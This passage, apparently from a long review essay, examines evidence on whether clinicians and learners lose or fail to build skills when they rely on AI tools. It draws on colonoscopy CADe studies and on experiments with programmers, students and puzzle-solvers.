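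A more accurate model doesn't help when the system is down. Wachter warns that deskilling could endanger patients even if the tools were perfect, because not every health system has them and a doctor who is used to AI may move to an employer who doesn't provide it. Poon has already seen how doctors react: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Wider access and dependable backups would reduce the need for doctors to work without AI, whether or not the model improved.

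How much skill clinicians need to keep also depends on how long the patient can wait. Sánchez describes image software for diabetic eye disease that works without a specialist reading the result, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 people. If the software fails for a day, the clinic can usually rebook the screening, but a patient with chest pain needs to be seen immediately.

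Better models do more than anything else to reduce the need for people to catch errors. If a model is right in 80% of cases and doctors catch half its errors, 10% of patients still end up with a wrong diagnosis. If a later model is right in 98% of cases and nobody checks it, only 2% do. Checking the later model could even raise the error rate. A doctor who caught all its errors but wrongly overturned 3% of its correct answers would leave nearly 3% of patients with a wrong diagnosis.

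Another model might also catch errors better than a person. In the Polish-language consultations, Doctorina's first diagnosis was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the other four models was right in 19 of them. All five systems were wrong in the other eight, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too. This supports the obsolescence argument, although a hospital would still have to decide which model to trust when two disagree.

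People still outperform language models at some checking tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, senior physicians found basic errors in ultrasound reports with 75% accuracy and junior physicians with 58%, while open-source and proprietary language models averaged 42% and 43%. The gap between senior and junior physicians suggests that experience helps, although the errors were not specifically ones that a model had made.

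Ahmad responds to the stethoscope comparison by arguing that medical AI needs long-term human supervision, because its accuracy can change with its surroundings. A model that was right in 98% of cases last year may be right less often now. If so, the calculation that made checking look unnecessary no longer holds, and the hospital needs some way to detect the decline.

Skilled doctors at the bedside may not be enough to judge whether a system is accurate. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge accuracy across a population.

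That kind of supervision needs independent labels even with a better model, because without them nobody can know that the model is better. Sometimes events supply the label, as interval cancers did in MASAI, but often only expert judgment can. Physicians graded o1's diagnoses and rated the treatment plans of Doctorina and Claude Opus 5, so the evidence that models outperform doctors depends on doctors who can judge a case for themselves.

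Doctors may not all need to keep every skill, because a small group of specialists could check a model's accuracy, provided they had kept in practice without it. If the model is right about 95% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within two percentage points would require them to label about 460 randomly chosen cases (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02²). But a random sample of that size would more likely than not include nobody with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. To check the model on that disease, the specialists would have to seek out cases and recognise them without the model's help.

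## Whether experienced professionals lose skills they had

Specialists can check a model's work only if they keep their own skills while using it. Researchers have tested this most directly in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths to remove. Teams in Poland, Norway and Japan each measured how well doctors performed without computer-aided detection (CADe) after they had worked with it. The teams studied image software, not language models, and their results differed.

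### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) used records from four Polish centres that adopted CADe in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment then automatically switched CADe on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies that the same doctors performed without it in roughly the three months before and after its adoption. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

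The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before they started using CADe, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without CADe, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

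Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because these doctors had barely reduced theirs. In the procedures the researchers counted, each endoscopist averaged 42 unassisted colonoscopies before CADe arrived and 34 afterwards, along with 39 assisted ones. A skill built over 28 years is also unlikely to fade from disuse in three months. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that doctors come to rely on the prompts and are less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when CADe was on. If so, the doctors lost vigilance more than ability and might recover quickly.

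In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors had redirected their skill. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot growths might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what she finds. They do not consider this shift harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong. But the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas when the software was off, and nothing the researchers measured had improved to compensate.

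### What else changed in Poland

The centres' caseload changed that winter along with the doctors' exposure to CADe. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the first centre adopting the software. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before CADe to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without the software.

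A heavier caseload could lower detection if doctors hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on the obvious check, withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since the screening procedures had stopped. Even if they were not, patients from a waiting list might have had fewer adenomas to find.

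The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients would be expected to have opposite effects on the ADR. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But 45% of them were men, compared with 38% earlier, and men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the larger share of men should have raised the ADR, which makes its fall more striking. Their analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it split age only at 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the groups probably still affect the result, and finds it unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to a day without CADe.

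Comparison with a similar centre that never adopted CADe would have helped a great deal. If that centre's ADR had also fallen that winter, the likely explanation would be the patients or the caseload. Without such a centre, the nearest comparison is the 734 colonoscopies that the same doctors performed with CADe switched on. The ADR in these was 25.3%, higher than on days without the software but below the 28.4% from before it arrived. This pattern would appear if the endoscopists had lost skill and the software partly made up for it, but also if their skill was unchanged and their patients had fewer adenomas.

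Anyone who looked only at the later period would think CADe had raised the ADR by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of CADe in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it. If so, the gains used earlier to calculate how much skill loss is tolerable are too high. Zhou replies that one would have to check for each trial whether the doctors in the comparison group had used CADe before.

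Critics also object, according to Margondai and colleagues, that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly in the study, which is difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds for adenomas per colonoscopy, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in ADR. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the number of adenomas varies so much from one patient to the next.

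The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, which doctors kept finding at a rate of about 0.06 per colonoscopy. They also found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique finds the cancer figures somewhat reassuring and explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small growths. But there were so few advanced adenomas that the confidence interval for the change in their detection rate runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about half.

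Siddique also concludes that the best performers declined most. The two centres with the highest starting ADRs, 29.4% and 39.7%, did have the largest falls, but Budzyń and colleagues offer regression to the mean as an explanation. An unusually high ADR over three months is probably due in part to luck, so the centre's next ADR will tend to be lower whatever equipment it uses.

The fall was also uneven among the 19 endoscopists. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 men's ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why CADe would affect women more, and a result that depends this heavily on five people could easily be different with another five.

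In December 2025, three of the researchers replied to letters about the study. They describe their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems fair, and call for trials with better control conditions, but their reply does not discuss the suspended screening programme or the change in patients. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure unassisted detection, but it can't establish that CADe caused the fall, and the six-point drop is a poor guide to the size of any effect elsewhere.

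### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a study, planned in advance, that followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had CADe, while they used it, and after it was removed. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

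Instead of using ADR, the Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality registry prefers this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 304/1,075 (28.3%) | 291/1,088 (26.7%) | 284/1,045 (27.2%) |
| Seven less experienced | 216/678 (31.9%) | 257/651 (39.5%) | 173/476 (36.3%) |

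Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six found polyps less often after CADe than before it, and the other three more often.

The less experienced endoscopists had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Their combined detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% because the share of colonoscopies each of them performed changed. Two of the seven, both with above-average detection rates, performed about a quarter of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and half in the last, while three others performed only 56 between them in the last. After the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), almost no change.

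The experienced group's steady results are not very reassuring, because CADe hadn't helped that group. Their detection rate was slightly lower with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it, and mention that some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced endoscopists did benefit from CADe, so they are a better test of whether people who rely on it lose anything when it is removed, but their group also had the fewest procedures after removal.

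Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for much longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. From 2021 to 2023, one Japanese centre had CADe in half its endoscopy rooms, and its endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe to 2,356 without it, using the patients' recorded characteristics. Fifty-three endoscopists took part, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

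Okumura and colleagues kept a running tally of each group's results to track whether detection rose or fell over time. Endoscopists who had an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% before computer-aided detection arrived kept improving in the procedures they performed without it. Those with a lower rate showed no significant change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons. Ordinary experience could have hidden a loss caused by the software, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe. A supportive editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), acknowledges that the research team included developers of the CADe system and that all the data came from one centre.

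Others have questioned whether the two sets of patients were alike. Henry and East (2026) point out in their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers without CADe than with it. They suspect that the software distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura gives the counts as 31 without CADe and 16 with it, but thinks unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause, because the cancers were large enough to see without software.

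Henry and East's explanation would mean that CADe harmed patients, while Okumura's would mean that the matching left important differences between the groups. This dispute affects the deskilling result less, because that result depends on how detection changed over time in the unassisted procedures. The imbalance would undermine it only if the patients in those procedures had also changed over the three years.

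### Whether the results conflict

Timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear after CADe is removed. An endoscopist who is used to seeing the software mark growths may search less thoroughly on a day when it is off, but search as carefully as before once it has been permanently removed.

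They would also matter in different situations. A hospital worried about outages should give more weight to the Polish result, because its doctors would lose the tool for a day while still in the habit of using it. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a doctor who moves to a hospital without CADe and has months to readjust.

But timing cannot be the whole explanation. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without CADe, for three years, and their unassisted detection did not decline. It may have dipped in the first few months and then recovered, which a three-year trend could easily hide, or something else may have lowered detection in Poland.

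The results may also differ less than they appear to, because their confidence intervals overlap. The interval for the Polish odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89, and the interval for the experienced Norwegians from 0.76 to 1.12, so an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 is compatible with both. For doctors who start at a detection rate of 28%, that would be a fall of roughly two to five percentage points.

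An effect of that size would be difficult to measure in either study. If the true fall were three points, a study as large as the Polish one would have only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant result. The result would be significant only if the observed fall were about 4.6 points or more, which would exaggerate the true fall by at least half.

Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a five-point rise while CADe was in use, not a loss afterwards. Given the number of colonoscopies the experienced group performed, the study had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall but only about a one in three chance of detecting a three-point fall. The real chances are probably lower, because these figures treat each colonoscopy as independent and colonoscopies by the same doctor are not fully independent.

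The studies also measured different things. CADe mainly helps doctors find small growths. If doctors lose the habit of searching for the smallest ones, the Norwegian measure, which starts at 5 mm, will miss much of that loss. It also depends on each endoscopist's estimate of a polyp's size, and these estimates vary considerably between doctors. But it includes sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous and which Budzyń and colleagues left out of their ADR. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers agree that any loss could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

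Neither measure directly shows whether patients came to harm. Doctors care about ADR because patients of endoscopists with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East argue that this connection probably exists because a high ADR reflects careful inspection. CADe can raise ADR by marking extra tiny adenomas, without the endoscopist inspecting the bowel more carefully, so the connection may weaken as CADe spreads. ADR should still be a reasonable measure of how carefully doctors inspect the bowel in unassisted colonoscopies.

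### Longer reliance on automation

If skills fade through disuse, three months of part-time assistance is a weak test. The accountants in Lenharo's example, who forgot routine tasks, had relied on automation for more than a decade. Their system had apparently done those tasks for them, so they got no practice, whereas an endoscopist using CADe still steers the instrument, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove.

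This makes the accounting case a closer match to deskilling as defined here than anything in the colonoscopy studies. But it concerns conventional software, and one example cannot show how often such losses occur or how quickly they begin. It may also mix deskilling with never-skilling, because staff change over ten years, and an accountant who joined after the system was installed may never have learned to do the task by hand.

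The case suggests where to look for skill losses in medicine. AI support reduced practice far more for radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial than for the Polish endoscopists. If disuse causes deskilling, a test of those radiologists' unassisted reading after several years would be more likely to show it. An early test that found no change would be less informative.

In software engineering, where language models are widely used, Margondai and colleagues found that the evidence on deskilling is limited to industry usage data and programmers' self-reports. Usage data can show that programmers accept more machine-written code, or that the code itself has changed, but not what they could write without the model.

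### Evidence on language models

There is very little direct evidence about whether experienced professionals lose skills by using language models. Sánchez's search covered language models as well as image software, and it found only the Polish colonoscopy study. He selected studies by himself and his count leaves out the Norwegian and Japanese research, so he may also have missed work on language models. Even so, reviewers who look for this evidence keep returning to the same Polish study.

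The nearest evidence on generative AI comes from surveys. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 knowledge workers, which covered 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI thought less critically. This supports the claim that trust reduces checking, but the survey covered work done with the tool, and someone who chooses not to think hard about a task may still be able to.

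A study by Gerlich (2025), also cited by Margondai and colleagues, comes closer to measuring ability. People who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, and the association was strongest among the youngest. The study was correlational, so it doesn't show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or whether people who already found such tasks difficult turned to AI more. If the second explanation is right, a hospital's heaviest users of a language model might have weaker diagnostic skills than their colleagues even though the model didn't cause the difference.

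The Polish trial avoided this problem because the equipment switched CADe on and off by date, whatever the doctor preferred. Professionals usually decide when to consult a language model, and may do so most on the cases they find hardest. Comparing their assisted and unassisted cases would then mostly show differences in how hard the cases were.

A hospital could get better evidence by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before the model's advice appears, and having experts grade those diagnoses over several months without seeing the advice. A decline would suggest deskilling and an improvement upskilling, though the hospital would still need a comparison group. Even then, the Polish result, if it is real, suggests that a doctor who knows advice is coming may put less effort into her first answer than one who has to work alone.

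Without such measurements, people tend to extrapolate from colonoscopy to language models. There are three reasons to expect language models to cause greater losses. A language model can produce a whole diagnosis or letter, so the doctor loses far more practice than an endoscopist who uses CADe. The pilot studies also suggest that cognitive skills fade sooner than manual ones. Finally, an endoscopist who checks a mark on the screen still practises recognising growths, while a doctor who accepts a diagnosis because checking it takes too much work gets no practice at diagnosing.

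But language models may cause smaller losses, or at least different ones. CADe works in real time and may change where doctors look, whereas a language model that drafts a letter after the consultation doesn't affect how the doctor examined the patient. A language model can also give reasons that a doctor might learn from, which a box on a screen does not. And if the fall in the Polish study came mainly from doctors waiting for a prompt, it has no close parallel in work where the professional has to choose to ask a question before anything appears.

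The colonoscopy studies therefore support a modest inference about language models. They show that an expert's performance without a tool can't be assumed to stay the same after she starts using one, but that it doesn't always fall. They can't be used to estimate how much diagnostic reasoning, legal analysis or programming ability an experienced professional would lose, because a six-point fall in ADR has no equivalent in those skills, and nobody has yet reproduced that fall even in colonoscopy.

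## Whether newcomers fail to build skills

The Polish endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience. If working with CADe did make them worse at searching alone, they could probably recover by practising without it. A trainee who has always worked with a tool has no earlier skill to recover, so if the tool fails, she has to learn the task from the beginning, possibly while a patient waits.

A newcomer may also lose more from each task she hands over to a model. An expert who lets a model draft a diagnosis has already made thousands herself, but a trainee who does so loses practice she needs to learn to diagnose. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people build an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that seeing the finished product is no substitute.

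This argument is theoretical, and teachers have always taught partly by showing finished work. A beginner can also get stuck on something trivial, such as an unexplained term, and a model can get her past it. Assistance could therefore help or harm a learner. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving some learners a model, then taking it away and testing everyone.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

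In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio to complete two short tasks with it. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. Half the programmers, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to code, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

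The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them required the ideas that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the unaided group learned more. This explanation fits the gap in debugging, but it remains an inference because they did not vary the number of errors separately.

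They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 assisted programmers by how they had used the tool:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
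| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant. The other twelve averaged 33%. These people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so the scores do not show that learners can use a model safely if they ask it to explain things. Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), also says that this part of the analysis does not show cause and effect.

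Both researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. Shen was in its fellowship programme and Tamkin was an employee. Their result is unfavourable to the company's products, and they registered their marking scheme before running the experiment.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although the summary calls them "mostly junior". They were new to the library but not to programming. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience, which supports Greengrass's point that a senior professional is a novice when she meets something new. The result is weaker evidence about people learning to program for the first time, who might rely on the assistant more and know less about what to ask it.

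The experiment was also small. Six people in the unaided group and three in the assisted group got full marks on a preliminary test of related concepts, so the unaided group may have had a slight head start. The paper gives the difference between the averages as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. A programmer who expected to need Trio again the next week would have had more reason to learn it.

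### Arithmetic and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some participants could use a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

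| Experiment | People analysed | Share solved alone, after AI and without AI | Share skipped, after AI and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 and 0.74 | 0.20 and 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 and 0.77 | 0.10 and 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 and 0.89 | 0.08 and 0.01 |

The first experiment overestimated the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. The AI group therefore kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant in the reading experiment, which also screened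 people beforehand, though with a single question.

The researchers emphasise the skipping, which they interpret as a loss of persistence. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solved problems. Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, roughly half the gap would remain, so that group also got more answers wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have come from carelessness, because pay did not depend on correct answers. Someone annoyed at losing the assistant had little reason to try, unlike a resident working alone on a night shift.

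The experiments show that people who have just practised a task do better at it than people who have just watched a machine do it. They do not show anyone failing to acquire a skill, because the participants had already learned fractions at school. The result is relevant to never-skilling only if the missed practice accumulates over a training programme.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had an assistant. The assistant can't have caused that last difference, because neither group used it. The people who ignored the assistant were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally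 well on the short pretest. Self-selection could also account for some of the low scores among people who used the assistant to get answers.

### Logic puzzles

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence how much help people used. They had 124 adults put six objects in order according to a set of rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. The "AI" was a button, not a language model. Pressing it always revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point.

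The researchers randomly assigned people to have no button, a cheap one or a more expensive one. By the end, people without a button had improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with the expensive button by 1.66 and those with the cheap one by 1.32. This order fits the idea that help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap button and no button met only a lenient threshold for significance (one-sided p < 0.10), and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. The cheap-button group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 seconds for the group without a button.

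In a separate comparison, the 49 people who asked for hints placed 3.42 objects a minute in the final phase, and the 75 who did not placed 3.86. This difference is more striking but is weaker evidence, because people who were struggling had more reason to ask, so the hints may not have caused it. Using a statistical model that accounted for starting ability, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working before asking for help improved more, while the number of hints they requested made no difference. This matches the pattern among the programmers, but here too people chose how to work, so their approach may not have caused the improvement.

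When the researchers used people's performance in the study's middle phase to predict how they would do alone, they overestimated those who had used hints and underestimated those who had not. A supervisor who judges residents by their model-assisted notes could make the same mistake.

### Consultants doing data science

All these experiments used tasks that participants could manage by themselves, but the consulting firm BCG (2024) gave its staff work that was mostly beyond them. 480 consultants completed two of three data science tasks: cleaning data with Python code, building a predictive model, and checking statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced. BCG tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ran the experiment with scholars from Boston University and researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It concluded that the tool lets employees do tasks they could not do the day before.

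Afterwards everyone took a knowledge test without the tool. In an article for Fortune (2024), the experimenters report that the consultants who had used it did no better than their peers. Using the tool had not made them data scientists, and the experimenters call it an "exoskeleton" because the extra ability disappears when the user stops using it.

The consultants did no worse than their peers either, so the result is a lack of gain rather than evidence of harm. Shen and Tamkin found that people who used a model learned less than people who worked alone, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for a programmer to learn from unaided. A consultant who cannot write Python may learn little from an hour of failing to write it, so people that far from being able to do a task may lose little learning by using a model. An employer would still be wrong to assume that the consultant can check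 the model's statistics.

### When AI improves learning

Other experiments have found that people learn more with a model. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen groups could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of them did. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%.

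A week later the gain was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller, later gain may be more trustworthy.

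Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but showed no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. This comparison is fragile because only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten students, had ChatGPT write for them, and because students chose how to use it.

The gain is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average improvement of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many studies in this field test customised tutors rather than ordinary chatbots, and the difference may matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Turkish high schools in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered students' later unaided scores, while a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

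Incentives probably explain part of why ChatGPT helped these undergraduates when a similar assistant held back the programmers. The students had a fixed amount of time, and their pay depended on how well they did. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more reading. The programmers earned the same however much they learned, and they were trying to finish quickly.

The tests also measured different things. The students answered multiple-choice questions about facts and concepts, which a person can learn by reading a good explanation. The programmers had to find errors in code, which probably takes practice. Professional training involves both kinds of learning, so a resident might use a model to learn how a drug works and still fail to learn when to prescribe it. On a busy ward, though, a resident's situation is closer to the programmers', because she has patients to discharge and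 isn't paid for what she remembers.

Among working professionals, the results seem to depend on what people already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may see why the model's wording is better than their own, while junior lawyers may just accept it. But in an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI, so people who start with less do not always learn less.

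### Medical students and residents

Much of the medical writing about never-skilling is opinion, including Bedard's worry about his residents and a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on medical education by Ke and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite as a perspective, not an experiment. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning. The anecdote shows what never-skilling might look like, but she might have struggled just as much before language models existed.

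Tsim and colleagues also cite experiments on medical students. In one, by Teng and colleagues, students who saw misleading AI-generated explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. The experiment directly measured how students performed with the tool but not what they could do alone, so it shows neither mis-skilling nor never-skilling.

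Trainees' own impressions are not reliable evidence of their skills. In a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students, which Tsim and colleagues describe, at least 95% overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a virtual patient. The study did not involve AI, so the students' poor judgment of their own ability cannot be attributed to it. But learners do sometimes notice when they have learned less. The programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who did not, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

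The closest measurement of newcomers' unaided skill comes from the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, but they were using image software and were not complete beginners. None of this evidence shows whether doctors who train with a language model will be able to diagnose without it.

### From one hour to several years

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human abilities, lists when each study measured its outcomes, typically at the end of the session or immediately after each decision. The one-week delay in the undergraduate experiment is long by that standard, but short compared with a medical residency, which takes years.

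A gap after an hour can shrink or grow over that time. Suppose a trainee learns a share *r* of what she does not yet know about a skill with each case. After *n* cases, she has mastered 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* of it. If *r* is 5% when she works alone and 2.5% when a model helps, she has mastered 40% of the skill after ten cases alone and 22% after ten with help. That difference is about the same size as the gap between the two groups of programmers. After 100 cases the figures are 99% and 92%, so most of the gap has closed.

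But this depends on her learning something from every case. If she hands over every case entirely and learns nothing from them, she never catches up. Rare diseases are a problem even if she learns a little each time, because she may see only two or three patients with a given disease during her training. Never-skilling may therefore most affect the skills she seldom has a chance to practise, while her everyday work looks fine.

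Habits could also widen the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels harder, which makes them more likely to ask again, but they did not test this over time. Newer tools also leave people with less to do. Anthropic expects coding agents, which carry out whole tasks, to affect learning more than the chat assistant in its experiment did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

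On the other hand, some skill gaps that remain at the end of an experiment would be corrected in a real job. Code that a programmer does not understand will eventually break, and she will have to fix it. Supervisors ask questions, and examiners fail people who lack the skills. A learner who finds gaps in her skills can change how she uses the model, which nobody has time to do in a one-hour experiment.

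The short experiments suggest that people who hand over a task they could have learned from usually learn less from it, while people who use a model to explain things may learn as much as or more than they would alone. The experiments were too short to show how these effects add up over a career, which depends on how often trainees do each and whether anyone makes them work unaided.

The available field data are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that recent cohorts in elite training practise differently from earlier ones, in a way that resembles practice with AI. Its tests suggest that the shift is real and does not just reflect differences in skill, but they do not establish that AI caused it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised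 exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could have existed before ChatGPT.

A long-term trial would need a comparison group that does not use AI, which may be the hardest part to arrange. In early versions of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, during a task that took about an hour. A residency programme would have to enforce the same rule for years, and most trainees already use AI.

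## Whether professionals can tell when the model is wrong

A resident who never learned to diagnose has little chance of spotting a wrong diagnosis. An experienced doctor has a better chance, but only if she uses her skill to check the model's draft. Hospitals that keep a "human in the loop" rely on this check. AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care research, cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in the advice they receive, or by choosing cases that the software got wrong.

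### Two ways to misplace trust

A professional can accept bad advice or reject good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the first "misuse" of automation and the second "disuse". Researchers now usually call them "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". People may under-rely on a system because they overrate their own ability, or because they have seen it make a mistake.

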